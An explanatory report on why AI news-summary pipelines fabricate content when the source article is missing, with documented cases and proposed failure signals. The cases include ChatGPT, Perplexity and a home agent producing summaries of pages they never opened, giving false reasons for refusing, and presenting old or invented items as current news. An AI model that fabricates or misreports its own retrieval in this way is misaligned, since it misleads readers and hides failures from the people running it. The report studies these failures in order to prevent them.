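# Fabricated news summaries when the source is missing, and explicit failure signals as a remedy

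## How an automated news summary is made and how its source can go missing

An automated news summary is a short account of recent events that a language model writes from articles another program has fetched. Companies include these summaries in search engines, chat assistants and news apps, and hobbyists set up their own to get a digest by email each morning. The program that fetches the articles, passes them to the model and delivers the summary is called a summarising pipeline, and it often runs on a schedule with nobody watching.

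Sometimes the article never arrives, or it arrives empty, damaged, cut short or out of date. This report calls all of these cases a missing source. The model can still write a fluent summary with names, figures and links, and the pipeline will deliver it like any other. Such a summary is a fabrication, meaning that it presents as fact content that the retrieved material does not support. Researchers have studied fabrication mostly in general-purpose agents, which are language models that can call outside software to look up a record or read a file. Controlled experiments on news products are much rarer, so applying these findings to news digests requires some inference.

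### One article's path through the pipeline

Suppose a digest scheduled for seven in the morning should include a local newspaper's report on a council budget vote. A scheduler, typically the Unix program cron, starts a script at the set time. The script first has to find the article. It can read the newspaper's feed, a machine-readable list of the latest stories (usually in RSS format), or have the model search the web.

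In *Why Your AI News Aggregator Misses Half the Stories*, the developer Alan West explains that when a feed changes its address or structure, the code that reads it returns an empty list, and the aggregator's developer never notices. If a site limits how many requests it will answer, the script may get only part of the data and treat the missing part as if there were no new stories.

With web search, the search may not happen at all. It runs only if the model generates a tool call, which is a request to outside software. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the search function of its Claude models, the model determines from the prompt when to search. Requests about recent events should trigger a search, and developers can encourage the model to search more readily, but the model still makes the choice. A search that does run can match no pages, in which case the tool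 returns an empty list. It can also target the wrong year. *Platform Comparisons*, a set of tests by rhyannonjoy of web tools on six platforms, found that OpenAI's search added dates from the model's training period to its queries, although the tests ran in 2026. Such a query could easily return an earlier year's budget vote.

Once the script has the right address, it requests the page. Many publishers bar AI crawlers through robots.txt, a file stating which automated visitors may read a site. Claude's page-reading function then returns an error code, "url_not_allowed", as Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents. If the article is behind a paywall, the server may instead send the headline, the opening paragraph and a subscription offer. Some sites put a cookie-consent page in front of the article. If the newspaper has moved or deleted the story, the server may send a different page. Google's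 *Farewell to soft 404s* (2008) describes sites that respond to a non-existent address with their homepage or an error page, marked with the code for success instead of 404, the code for "not found".

Pages that depend on JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, cause a related problem. The server sends a nearly empty frame, and the browser fills in the text. Anthropic states that its fetch tool does not support such pages. The server still reports success because, as the web reference site http.dev explains, it did deliver the frame, and any error message appears only later, in the browser. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, by rhyannonjoy, describes a test in which a long programming tutorial came back as a title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a menu. In that test, Claude correctly identified the missing content. An "enable JavaScript" notice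 in place of the council story would be the same sort of payload (the content a tool call returns).

The script then extracts the text by stripping out menus, advertising and layout code, and usually keeps the rest only up to a length limit. When rhyannonjoy set that limit to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments used to measure text for models), the page broke off in the middle of a link, before the tutorial began. With no limit set, the tool stopped at around 20,700 characters, and Claude attributed the missing remainder to JavaScript in its report. On Cursor, a coding assistant, rhyannonjoy found that the filtered text looked complete and the agents did not report a cut. These tests used software documentation, but a long news page with heavy navigation could lose its article text in the same way. The text may also be old. Anthropic notes that its fetch tool keeps copies of pages and may return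 one that differs from the live version, so a digest could pick up the afternoon's preview of the vote instead of the evening's result.

Whatever text remains goes into a prompt, below an instruction such as "Summarise this article in three sentences". The model writes the summary, a formatting step arranges the output into headline, text and link, and a delivery step sends the email. Longer digests often use the model twice, first to condense each article and then to combine the results, which adds another point where the source can be lost. *Agent API returns empty responses (HTTP 200) on generation calls* (2026), written by a customer of the industrial software company Cognite, reports that a model service intermittently returned a success code with no text. One prompt failed all twelve times it was tried, about an hour after a longer one had succeeded. If the first pass of a digest returned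 an empty reply like this, the second pass would have no source text for that article.

### Why the program records no error

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), an experimental study of agents, gives a definition that helps sort these cases. For a query q and a payload z, V<sub>q</sub>(z) = 1 if the payload contains valid and usable data for the query, and 0 otherwise. A reliable model answers from the payload in the first case and reports that retrieval failed in the second. Validity depends on the query as well as the page. For example, a paywall preview might be enough to answer "What was the council voting on?" but not "How did it vote?"

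A signalled failure is one reported in the tool's reply, for instance as a timeout or an error status. An unsignalled failure has a success-like status, but the content is null, empty, corrupted, cut off or otherwise unusable. The blocked crawler above is a signalled failure, while the consent page and the homepage served in place of a deleted story are unsignalled ones. A search that never ran is neither, since no tool returned anything. Whether a failure is signalled affects what the model does next. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that partial, plausible data drives fabrication, while models mostly report the failure honestly when access is denied outright.

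Ordinary software checks are poor at catching unsignalled failures. A program raises an exception when an operation cannot continue, for example because a connection drops or a file does not exist. An empty list or the text of a cookie notice is valid data, so the script carries on. In West's description, the scheduled job runs, the script exits with code 0, which by convention means success, and a cheerfully worded summary of incomplete data arrives.

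The web's success code, 200, offers little more protection, because it shows only that the server delivered a page, which could contain anything. In a post quoted by Search Engine Journal, the Google analyst Gary Illyes warned that crawlers use these codes to judge whether a fetch succeeded even when the page is "basically just an error message". Google then inspects the content and flags empty or error pages to site owners as soft 404s. A homemade news digest lacks this second check unless its developer writes one.

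A program can miss a failure even when the tool reports it. When Anthropic's search or fetch tool hits an error, the company's service still returns code 200, which indicates success, and places the error inside the response. According to the fetch tool's documentation, the model receives the error and continues its turn. This is a reasonable design for a conversation, because the model may be able to try another address. But a developer who checks only the code will think the request succeeded, and the reader will then learn of the failure only if the model mentions it.

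Empty results are harder still, because sometimes they are correct. A quiet day and a broken feed can produce the same empty list. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) gives the example of a support agent that tells a customer there is no record of an order, when the database copy it searched was ninety seconds behind. The post blames the tool, which returned "empty" without a reason, and argues that even a perfectly calibrated model cannot account for data it never received. That seems right about the cause, but it understates what the model can do. Given only an empty list, the model could still write "the search returned nothing" instead of "nothing happened".

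The model does not crash when its input is missing. It assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far, picks one and repeats. "Summarise this article" followed by a blank is still text, and its plausible continuations include both an ordinary-looking summary and a remark that there is no article. Which one appears depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the model's training, which often rewards guessing over saying "I don't know". Both are strings of words, so a script that forwards whatever it receives will email either an invented council vote or the message "I don't see an article here".

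Developers often try to control the output of this step by requiring a fixed format, or schema, with named fields for the headline, summary, date and link. OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs* says that its tool ensures the output fits the schema, but warns that the model will always try to fit it, which can lead to hallucinations (invented content) when the input is unrelated to the fields. Every field is compulsory, so the model has to supply a date unless the schema allows an empty value, and an invented date passes the format check as easily as a real one. A developer can allow the value "null" in a field, and OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence when the input does not suit the task, but the developer has to set this up before a source goes missing.

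*My AI Agent Kept Making Shit Up*, by the developer Stephan Miller, shows how these gaps combine. Miller set up an agent at home to gather AI news from feeds and Reddit and email him a digest each morning. It used the model DeepSeek V3 and ran on OpenClaw, a framework for hosting an agent on one's own machine. A policy file controlled which commands the agent could run. Miller entered "never" for the setting that governs approval prompts, but the software does not accept that value and silently deleted it. The agent then requested permission at seven in the morning to run its script, but nobody was there to approve it, and the requests timed out.

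Miller corrected the setting and thought he had solved the problem. The digests looked excellent, with tidy summaries and source links. Then he noticed that several of the links led nowhere and that every timestamp in the digests' log entries ended in :00 or :30, whereas timestamps in real logs are irregular. The script still could not run, and the model had been writing the digests without it. He eventually fixed this by having cron start the script directly, with no model between the script and the report. His account covers one installation and doesn't say how many digests were invented, so it is evidence of how the failure works but not of how common it is.

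### What older automation did with a gap

News organisations automated stories before they had language models, and the older method failed more obviously. In August 2023 the Columbus Dispatch and other Gannett newspapers published dozens of high-school sports recaps that a tool called Lede AI had built from box-score data, according to Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023). Lede AI filled in templates written by people rather than generating sentences. Its co-founder Jay Allred told On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle* that the system sorted each game into a scenario, such as a blowout or a late comeback, chose a template for that scenario, and inserted the variables.

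When a variable was left unfilled, readers could see it. One soccer report, on Worthington Christian's 2-1 win over Westerville North, had "WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT" and "LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT" where the names of the schools' mascots should have been. Duffy (2023), in *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*, reported for CNN that Gannett paused the experiment in all its local markets after social media users mocked the stories. The Dispatch updated several of them and added a note about errors in "coding, programming or style".

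Allred blamed bugs in code written specially for the Gannett launch, so the mascots' names may well have been in the data. Either way, the names didn't reach their slots in the template, and a template can't write around an empty slot. A language model missing the same name can supply a mascot, probably a believable one, since schools' mascots come from a fairly small stock of animals and warriors.

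Templates don't protect against wrong data, however. Lede AI took its results from ScoreStream, where fans often submit the scores, and Allred claimed the system was accurate only if that data was accurate. A mistyped score would have appeared in the sentence with no sign that it was wrong. Templates did expose missing data, which a language model tends to hide.

### Fabrication and distortion

A summary can also be wrong when its source arrived intact. If the council article gives a budget of £40 million and the summary gives £400 million, the model has distorted the article, and an editor can find the mistake by comparing the two. If the article never arrived, the editor has nothing to compare the summary with and has to look for the fault in the fetching step. A training module from the business software company Salesforce makes a similar distinction for customer-service agents, between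 an answer that exists in no verified source and one based on incomplete, outdated or inconsistent data. It warns that treating every wrong answer as the same problem wastes effort.

Cut-off text is a less clear case of a missing source. Remco Livain (2026), in *Claude Cowork said nobody replied. The reply was message 28*, describes a daily agent that compared his open tasks with his email and reported that a correspondent had not answered. The answer was the last message in a thread of twenty-eight, and the email search had not returned the whole thread. The messages the agent received were real, and it may have read them all correctly, but it made a claim about the whole thread from only part of it. This counts as fabrication under the definition used here, because the retrieved messages supported only the claim that none of them was a reply. Livain's case is one user's report about email,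 but a news digest that announces "no decision yet" from the first half of a council story would make the same mistake.

When its source is missing, a model can fabricate a summary, but it can also produce an honest failure report, which omits the content and correctly explains that it could not be obtained. Another possibility is an unfaithful refusal, which omits the content but gives a false reason, such as a policy that does not exist. Such a refusal would mislead a reader of the digest about why the content is missing, but not about the news itself.

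One proposed remedy is a null output, a defined result that software can recognise, meaning that the pipeline produced no summary and giving the reason. It gives the formatting step something valid to pass on when there is no news to format. A status declaration is a fixed line or field in which the model must report whether retrieval succeeded before it answers. Because the model writes this line itself, it can be wrong. A provenance record avoids relying on the model by logging separately what the pipeline fetched, from where, when and with what result. A grounding check tests whether the retrieved material supports the statements in the output. If the article is empty, the check should reject every sentence of the summary, as long as it compares them with the retrieved text and not with what another model learned about the council in training.

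## Summaries written without opening the page or running the search

A model can produce a summary of an article even when no program ever requested the page. This happened in four documented cases from 2023 to 2026, involving ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose. The product had no web access in the first case, but it did in the other three and, as far as the evidence shows, did not use it.

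### Guessing an article from its address

In early 2023 people often pasted a web address into ChatGPT and asked for a summary. ChatGPT could not open web pages at the time, but it often wrote a summary anyway. In *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet* (2023), the developer Simon Willison describes testing this with four addresses he had made up. All four appeared to belong to the technology news site Ars Technica, but none led to a page. The first contained the words "Taylor Swift is secretly a panda", and the second was about her discovering a new breed of panda. The other two were about her arguing for science education and differed only in date, with one marked March 2023, the month of the test, and the other March 2021.

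ChatGPT declined to summarise the two panda articles because they were fictional, and the March 2023 article because it came "from the future". For the March 2021 web address, it wrote a full summary in which Swift had tweeted in support of science education during a teachers' conference and had earlier backed the 2017 March for Science.

None of the refusals gave the true reason, which was that ChatGPT could not open any page, so they were unfaithful. They also made ChatGPT look as if it had checked, and Willison admits that the first two made him briefly wonder whether OpenAI had added web access. The science-education pair comes close to a controlled comparison, because only the year changed. ChatGPT had read neither article, and it wrote a summary only when the address described something that could already have happened. However, Willison reports one reply per address, and a model's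 replies can vary between attempts.

GPT-4, which OpenAI was then offering in preview, did somewhat better. Asked to list the processors on a Microsoft support page, it replied that it could not access live websites and that its training data ended in September 2021. This was an honest failure report, whereas the older ChatGPT had answered the same request with a list of processors. But when Willison gave GPT-4 the March 2021 address, it described an opinion piece by Swift for Ars Technica. The older ChatGPT had described a different article for the same address, and neither article existed. Willison found no pattern in when GPT-4 refused and when it invented.

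In another case, Willison gave ChatGPT a link to a Google document that anyone with the link could read. ChatGPT correctly said it could not access the document, but then misleadingly asked for a "publicly accessible link". A user who followed that advice would have tried to fix the document's sharing settings, which would not have helped.

News articles are especially easy to guess at in this way because publishers tend to put the headline, and often the date, in the URL. A feed entry contains much the same information. If a digest script passes the model a list of links and never fetches the articles, the model has roughly as little to work from as ChatGPT did in 2023. It can still write three believable sentences about a vote, including a made-up margin, from a URL containing "council-approves-budget".

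Given the same March 2021 web address, Microsoft's Bing chatbot instead searched for the address, then for the words in it, and replied that the article was not available. It then offered material about Swift from other sources, with citations. This was a poor substitute, since it covered an honorary doctorate and her love of nature and hardly touched science education, but the reader knew it did not come from the article. Bing also had an advantage over ChatGPT because it could read stored copies of pages that Microsoft's search engine had already visited.

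In August 2024, Willison added a note that his article was out of date because ChatGPT had long been able to browse. But the same situation still arises whenever someone asks a model about a page without giving it a working tool, as happened with Miller's home-made digest. Willison also warns in the note that other products may still summarize pages they haven't opened. His test for this remains useful: a user can take an address that an assistant appears to have read, add words to it until it leads nowhere, and ask for the summary again.

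### What a server log can prove

Once assistants could browse, a wrong summary could mean either that the model had garbled a page the program fetched or that the program had never fetched the page. The summary alone rarely shows which happened. In *Perplexity Is a Bullshit Machine* (Mehrotra and Marchman, 2024), two reporters at the technology magazine WIRED found a way to tell for one page.

They set up a website containing a single sentence, "I am a reporter with WIRED", and asked Perplexity's chatbot to summarise it. They watched the site's server log, which records each request the server receives, and found no evidence that Perplexity had tried to visit. The chatbot nevertheless produced a story about a girl named Amelia who follows a trail of glowing mushrooms through a magical forest called Whisper Woods.

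The log is the decisive evidence because the website's owner keeps it, so it doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes or the company displays, both of which proved unreliable. Perplexity's interface had a graphic that showed the chatbot "reading" particular sources before it replied, but the reporters concluded that in some cases it was not reading them. ChatGPT's first browsing mode, which Willison tried in spring 2023, displayed a similar notice when it had opened a page. A user can't tell from such a notice whether the chatbot opened the page.

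The chatbot's own explanation is even less reliable. When the reporters asked why it had made up a story, it replied that it clearly had not tried to read the page, "based on your observation of the server logs". This apparent confession repeated information from the reporters' question, and the chatbot might well have agreed if they had told it the log showed a visit.

A log can seem to show no visits from Perplexity if they came from a machine that nobody recognises. Perplexity published a list of its crawlers' network addresses, and none of them appeared in WIRED's logs, yet a machine outside that list had visited the websites of WIRED's parent company at least 822 times in three months. To link this machine to Perplexity, the reporters created another new website and asked the chatbot to summarise it. The machine's visit appeared in the log immediately afterwards. A log of this kind therefore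 records Perplexity's visits, including those from unlisted machines.

Second, a program can read a stored copy without leaving a trace on the original site, as Bing did. But a stored copy of the test page would have contained the sentence about the reporter, which has no connection with the story about Amelia. Given the log and the one-sentence page, the chatbot almost certainly invented the story. Mehrotra and Marchman say it is unclear why it did not open the page, or why it produced such a strange story.

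Asked about a WIRED story on police drones, Perplexity's chatbot wrote that the story ended with a drone following a man who had stolen truck tyres. The man had stolen an axe, and the citation led to a thirteen-year-old article about GPS trackers. After further prompts, the chatbot falsely claimed that WIRED had reported the theft of two bicycles by a named police officer in Chula Vista, California. The reporters infer that Perplexity was sometimes reconstructing articles from their addresses and from the extracts that search engines store. That would be the same guesswork that Willison found, with slightly more material to guess from. The inference is reasonable, but the reporters could not confirm it without access to Perplexity's internal records.

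Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, responded that the questions reflected "a deep and fundamental misunderstanding of how Perplexity and the Internet work". His statement did not dispute the specific findings, and he did not answer when the reporters asked whether he disputed them. He also said the company had been upfront that its answers may contain hallucinations. That defence does not address the complaint, because a reader who accepts that summaries contain mistakes still assumes the program opened the page.

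Marchman then repeated the exercise with the newly published investigation, asking three chatbots about it, according to *Perplexity plagiarizes Wired story about Perplexity* (Roush, 2024), which quotes his follow-up article. The responses from ChatGPT and Claude included hypotheses about the investigation's subject, along with a notice that they had no access to the article. The reader could therefore see that these were guesses, though they may have been no better than Perplexity's earlier ones.

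This time Perplexity wrote an accurate 287-word summary and copied one sentence exactly, the one about Amelia and the mushrooms. Yet the only attempt in WIRED's log by the machine the reporters had linked to Perplexity was a failed one on the day of publication. The text must have reached Perplexity by another route, or through a request missing from the log, since WIRED does not keep all its traffic records. The lack of a successful visit in the log therefore proves much less about a published article, which other sites quote and copy, than about a new page that exists in one place.

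These findings describe Perplexity as it worked in June 2024 and are poor evidence about the product today. The method is still useful, because anyone with a website can repeat it, and the operator of a summarising pipeline can keep an equivalent log of every fetch the pipeline makes.

### Daily digests of old news

Willison and the WIRED reporters read the replies to their requests at once, checking for problems. Nobody does that for a scheduled digest. OpenAI added scheduled digests to ChatGPT in January 2025 with a feature called Tasks, which runs a request at a set time and notifies the user by email or phone. Fortune (2025) gave the example of a subscriber asking for a daily overview of financial news at market close.

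Within days, a user in the OpenAI community forum thread *New Feature "Tasks" (Beta) rolling out* (2025) described trying to get a daily news digest. At first the task only reminded the user to check the news. After an edit it delivered news, but from the United States and in English. The user then specified a country and a language, and the next digest looked right, with four items on politics, the economy, technology and climate, each with a source.

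The user checked them and found that the politics item dated from 2022 and the economy item from late 2023. The climate item was not from that day, and the user could not find the technology story anywhere. Each source link led to a news site's home page rather than an article. On 18 January the user reported four more items with the same kind of link and news from 2023.

The user concluded that the model was not searching the web and was generating the news from its training data. In a later thread, *What's Wrong With Scheduled Tasks?*, another user reached the same conclusion after trying for months to get a daily summary. They had tried various settings and prompts in the desktop browser and the Android app, but the digests still contained generic items or events from 2023. A third user suspected that the model had tried to search but the search had failed.

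These diagnoses come from users who could not see what the software had done. The home-page links fit the first theory well, because search results normally include each article's address, whereas a model relying on its training data can produce a large newspaper's home page but is much less likely to produce the address of that morning's story. Old dates are weaker evidence, because a search can also return old news, especially when the query contains an outdated year, as in rhyannonjoy's tests. A failed search could leave the model in the same position as no search at all, and the digest would look the same to the recipient.

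The old items may well have been accurate accounts of events in 2022 and 2023, but if the users are right, they still count as fabrications because the digest presented them as today's news. They are also harder to catch than a story about glowing mushrooms, because a reader who vaguely remembers a minister's resignation may take the item for a new development. This user found the problem only by trying to follow the links, and links to real news sites reassure readers who don't click on them. The posts are few and come from people who had a complaint, so they can't show how many digests went wrong.

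OpenAI has since rebuilt scheduled tasks. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced the new version on 17 June 2026 and described all tasks as "faster and more reliable". Users now have a page that shows their active tasks and when each will next run. Monitoring tasks can search the web and notify the user only when there is something worth reporting. OpenAI also withdrew Pulse, a separate product that sent daily updates, and suggested that its users schedule a daily briefing instead. In August it opened scheduled tasks to free users, who can have three at a time.

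According to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task pauses when an action needs approval and waits for the user to review it. Miller's agent, in a similar position, wrote the digest anyway. A task can also finish a run without posting an update, and the run still counts against the user's allowance. The page does not cover what a user sees if a web search fails. If a failed search also produces no update, the user of a monitoring task cannot distinguish it from a run that found no news.

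The 2025 reports therefore concern a version that OpenAI has replaced, and they should not be used to describe the current one. The company's statement that tasks are more reliable also doesn't show how often a briefing is sent without a search having been run.

### The decision to search

A more recent error led to a dispute about its cause. In January 2026, hours after United States forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked several AI products about the event. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela.

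CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, reports that WIRED called such replies "expected behavior". WIRED attributed them to the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data, which was in September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT WIRED used.

The Tow Center disagreed. If the cutoff were the limiting factor, it argued, ChatGPT would give outdated answers to this question every time. But when the Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so the difference was whether ChatGPT ran a search.

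An AI product with web search does not search for every question, because searching takes time and computing power. An automated routing system determines when to use a tool based on signals in the question and its context. The companies do not disclose how their routing works, and the Tow Center says the process probably changes constantly. The system can wrongly treat training data as sufficient for a question that only fresh reporting can answer.

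The argument shows that the cutoff is not a complete explanation. It is less conclusive about routing, since it rests on one retest of one question. By 5 January there was far more coverage to find, and OpenAI could have adjusted the product after the first replies drew attention. A search in the first hours could also have run and returned nothing useful. A record of what ChatGPT did during WIRED's test would settle the matter, as the server log did for Perplexity, but the Tow Center does not cite one.

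Perplexity, which had also denied the capture, gave some support to the routing explanation in its own case. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center understands this to mean that something about the wording or context led the system to spend less computing power on the question, so the answer could have relied on stale data. If so, software that the user cannot see limited the computing power used for a question about a breaking story, and the answer gave no sign of this.

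The two readings are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The routing explains why a model did not search, and the cutoff explains what it could draw on instead. The real disagreement between WIRED and the Tow Center is over responsibility. WIRED advised readers that these products are likely to be out of date. The Tow Center objects that users cannot predict whether a product will search, because that depends on signals they neither see nor control. Since the companies advertise live search as the feature that keeps answers current, it considers failing to search on a plain question about current events a product defect. That seems the stronger position for products sold with live search, although it would not apply to a model that a developer has not connected to any tools.

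The wording of the denials made matters worse. Perplexity said that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025", which was true and might have warned a careful reader. But it also told the user that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. A model with no search results could accurately have written that it had no information about such an event. These replies instead denied the event and suggested that someone had misled the user.

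A scheduled digest would probably have failed differently. Nobody would have asked it about Maduro, so it would have had no claim to deny. If its search had not run that morning, it could have left out the biggest story of the day and filled the space with older stories, as in the forum users' digests.

Of the four cases, this one is the most likely to reflect a continuing problem. Willison's ChatGPT lacked a web tool, which OpenAI later added, but the products that denied Maduro's capture already had one. As long as software decides for each question whether to search, it will sometimes fail to search when it needs to.

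### How often models skip a tool they need

Individual cases cannot show how common this is. The best available figures come from *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a set of 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. None of the tasks concerns news. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, for example to look up a share price. In the other 250, the model should explain a general concept without using a tool.

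Each tool in the test is a stand-in that returns a preset value that differs from what the model probably remembers. If a model remembers a share price of around $180, the tool might return $247.83. An answer near $180 then shows that the model did not use the tool's result. The model first decides whether to call a tool. If it makes a valid call, it receives the result and is prompted for a final answer. A fixed set of rules and two other language models then classify the outcome by majority vote.

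The 19 models in the main comparison made no valid tool call in 11.80% (Grok-4.3) to 28.53% (Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model) of the tasks that required one. The rate was 15.64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.17% for GPT-5.4-Mini. This was the most common failure for every model except the small Llama-3.1-8B. Models seldom called the tool and then added invented data to its result, and none did so in more than 2.42% of tasks.

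These figures are more striking because the finance prompt requires the model to call the relevant tool whenever the user wants a specific value, and includes the instruction "Do not answer from memory." Most home-made digests probably have less explicit instructions.

However, the rates cover all skipped tasks, not only those that ended in fabrication. Soni counts a task as skipped if the model refused to answer or wrote out a tool call as ordinary text that the software never executed. A refusal may be honest. Some of the skipped tasks must have ended in invented values, but the published figures do not separate them.

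A general tendency to avoid tools does not fully explain the skipped calls either. The two Llama-3.1 models called tools in 77.73% and 98.39% of the tasks that needed none, yet made no valid call in more than a fifth of the tasks that needed one. Some of these failures may have been malformed calls, but Soni does not break the figure down. A model that searches often in testing can therefore still fail to search for a given morning's digest.

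These numbers may not apply directly to news. A request for today's headlines is a more obvious cue to search than a question about a drug interaction, so the rate of skipped searches could be lower for digests. The benchmark also covers only single requests and predates newer models such as GPT-6, which OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to in October 2026. But even at a modest rate of 15%, a daily digest would go out without a search about once a week.

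The closest match to the invented digests came from two smaller models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, which Soni left out of the main comparison. Neither made a valid tool call in the tasks that required one, yet several of their answers opened with "Per" and the name of a tool, then gave plausible values. Mistral-7b's failure may be partly due to the software that reads its calls, but the record for glm-4-9b shows that it made no call.

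The prompt probably contributed to this. Soni's instructions required a uniform answer format, and the finance prompt's example of a good answer begins by naming the tool that supplied the figure. A model could follow that format without calling any tool, just as it can fill in a required date field without having an article. In a news digest, an instruction to cite a source for every item can produce false attributions in the same way unless the program itself checks that the source was fetched.

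## An invented news outlet in Quebec and the wider record of news assistants

In September 2025, the journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy gave seven AI assistants the same prompt every morning. He describes the experiment in J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*. He asked, in French, for the day's five most important news events in Quebec, in order of importance. Each needed a short title, a three-sentence summary and at least one source, which had to be the exact address of an article and not an outlet's home page. He told the assistants they could search the web.

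Roy paid for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had Copilot through his employer, and used the free versions of DeepSeek, Grok and Aria, the assistant in the Opera browser. He recorded 839 responses and seems to have counted each news item separately, because seven assistants over thirty mornings would give only 210 replies. Five items per reply would have made 1,050, so some replies probably had fewer than five items or were missing, but Roy does not explain the difference.

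In the worst fabrication, Gemini reported that school bus drivers in Quebec had called a strike on 12 September and cited exemplefictif.ca (French for "fictional example"), an outlet that does not exist. School transport was disrupted that day, but the cause was a technical problem that had taken Lion Electric's buses off the road.

The address looks like a placeholder from sample code, and a reader who noticed it would be as suspicious as the readers who saw unfilled mascot names in Gannett's sports recaps. The story itself contained no such clue. A strike is a believable reason for school buses not running, and Gemini may have picked up the disruption from a headline or search extract without reaching an article that gave the cause. Roy kept the outputs but no record of the searches, so this is a guess.

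In 18% of the responses, the assistants cited no news outlet and relied on government websites, lobby groups or invented sources. Only 37% of the responses included a complete, legitimate link. Most of the other links led to a "not found" error, an outlet's home page or one of its section pages. Roy rated 47% of the summaries accurate, including four that were plagiarised, and just over 45% partly accurate.

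None of these percentages measures how often assistants fabricate news when a source is missing. A dead link may be a garbled address for an article that exists, and many of the faulty summaries came from articles the assistants had apparently found. Grok, for example, cited a La Presse story about 22 asylum seekers who travelled to the northern town of Chibougamau, and reported that they had been mistreated. La Presse had described the trip as a success, with job offers for 19 of them. In 111 items, Roy found conclusions that nobody in the cited articles had drawn, such as ChatGPT's statement that a road accident had "reignited the debate" on rural road safety. These are errors, but they have a different cause from the bus strike error.

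The prompt may have made invention more likely because it asked for five stories and did not explicitly allow fewer, or "none found" in place of a link. Quebec surely produces five news stories a day, but the assistants may not have been able to open that many articles, since Roy notes that most news media block AI crawlers. An assistant that had opened three could meet the request only by finding two more or making them up. Still, the request is a natural one, and an assistant could have ignored the count. Roy did not test a version that allowed gaps, so his results cannot show how much the wording mattered.

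### When "I'm unable to" was a common reply

The Reuters Institute's *'I'm unable to'* describes an older test that made a similar request for five items and got a very different result. In January and February 2024, researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, now called Gemini, to get the five top headlines from a named news site "now". They covered 15 outlets in each of ten countries and repeated the test three times. A paid version of ChatGPT with web access returned no news in 52–54% of cases, and Bard returned none in 95%. Almost all of these replies were some form of "I'm unable to access this website".

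ChatGPT refused more often when the source was unavailable, at a rate of 86% for sites that blocked its crawler and 20% for sites that did not. About eight in ten of the headlines it produced referred to real stories from the right outlet, though many were old or minor. About 3% of requests produced something too vague to match any story, such as "Politics: Articles discuss various political issues". The researchers found no headlines that were specific, convincing and fictitious.

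Asking a model for five items therefore does not force it to invent them. The comparison with Roy's test is loose, however. His prompt left the choice of outlet open, and a model can more easily report that it failed to open one named site than that it failed to find enough news. The Reuters Institute also suspected that the companies had set many of the refusals themselves. ChatGPT's refusal rate rose by about 15 percentage points between the first and second rounds, with identical prompts and no explanation.

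The study also found that 72% of ChatGPT's news-like replies in early 2024 linked only to the outlet's home page, even though most of the headlines were real. Home-page links, like those in ChatGPT's scheduled digests, are therefore weaker evidence of a skipped search than they seemed, at least for that generation of the product.

### The broadcasters' study

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest international tests of news assistants. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.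 The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists rated them without knowing which assistant had written each one.

Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially affect the reader's understanding of the answer or trust in it. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracies at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini raised the sourcing figure considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%.

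Across the shared questions and those the broadcasters added, the assistants declined to answer 17 times out of 3,113, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC-only round. The report interprets the fall as a greater willingness to answer "whether or not they are capable" of answering well. That may be right, but the test gave the assistants few good reasons to decline. The organisers chose the questions that the most broadcasters had published material on, and broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted the blocks while the answers were being collected. The 45% figure therefore describes assistants with better access to the news than they usually have, and is weak evidence of what they do when an article is out of reach.

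Some individual answers come closer to that situation. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced believable links to pages that did not exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted the articles. Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had published nothing on why people hate Tesla, when it had. Perplexity also correctly found no coverage of Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on the site of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, but it treated the lack of coverage as a denial and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had made no such salute.

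A BBC journalist complained that Gemini could not give "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'" and filled the gap with explanation instead. The few refusals were not necessarily better. Asked about the Frosta case, a major Norwegian story about a doctor accused of abusing patients, Copilot replied that the topic seemed to be off-limits, although NRK had covered it extensively. According to the report, a safety filter may have caused this refusal, in which case it did not depend on whether Copilot could find the news.

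The EBU's companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts such failures into types, including invented links, false claims about what a source has published, and refusals of legitimate questions. It uses "fabricated facts" only for statements that are wrong and appear to be made up. That excludes a correct guess, which counts as fabrication under the definition used here if nothing the assistant retrieved supported it. The categories describe what a journalist can see in an answer, which doesn't show whether a search returned any results.

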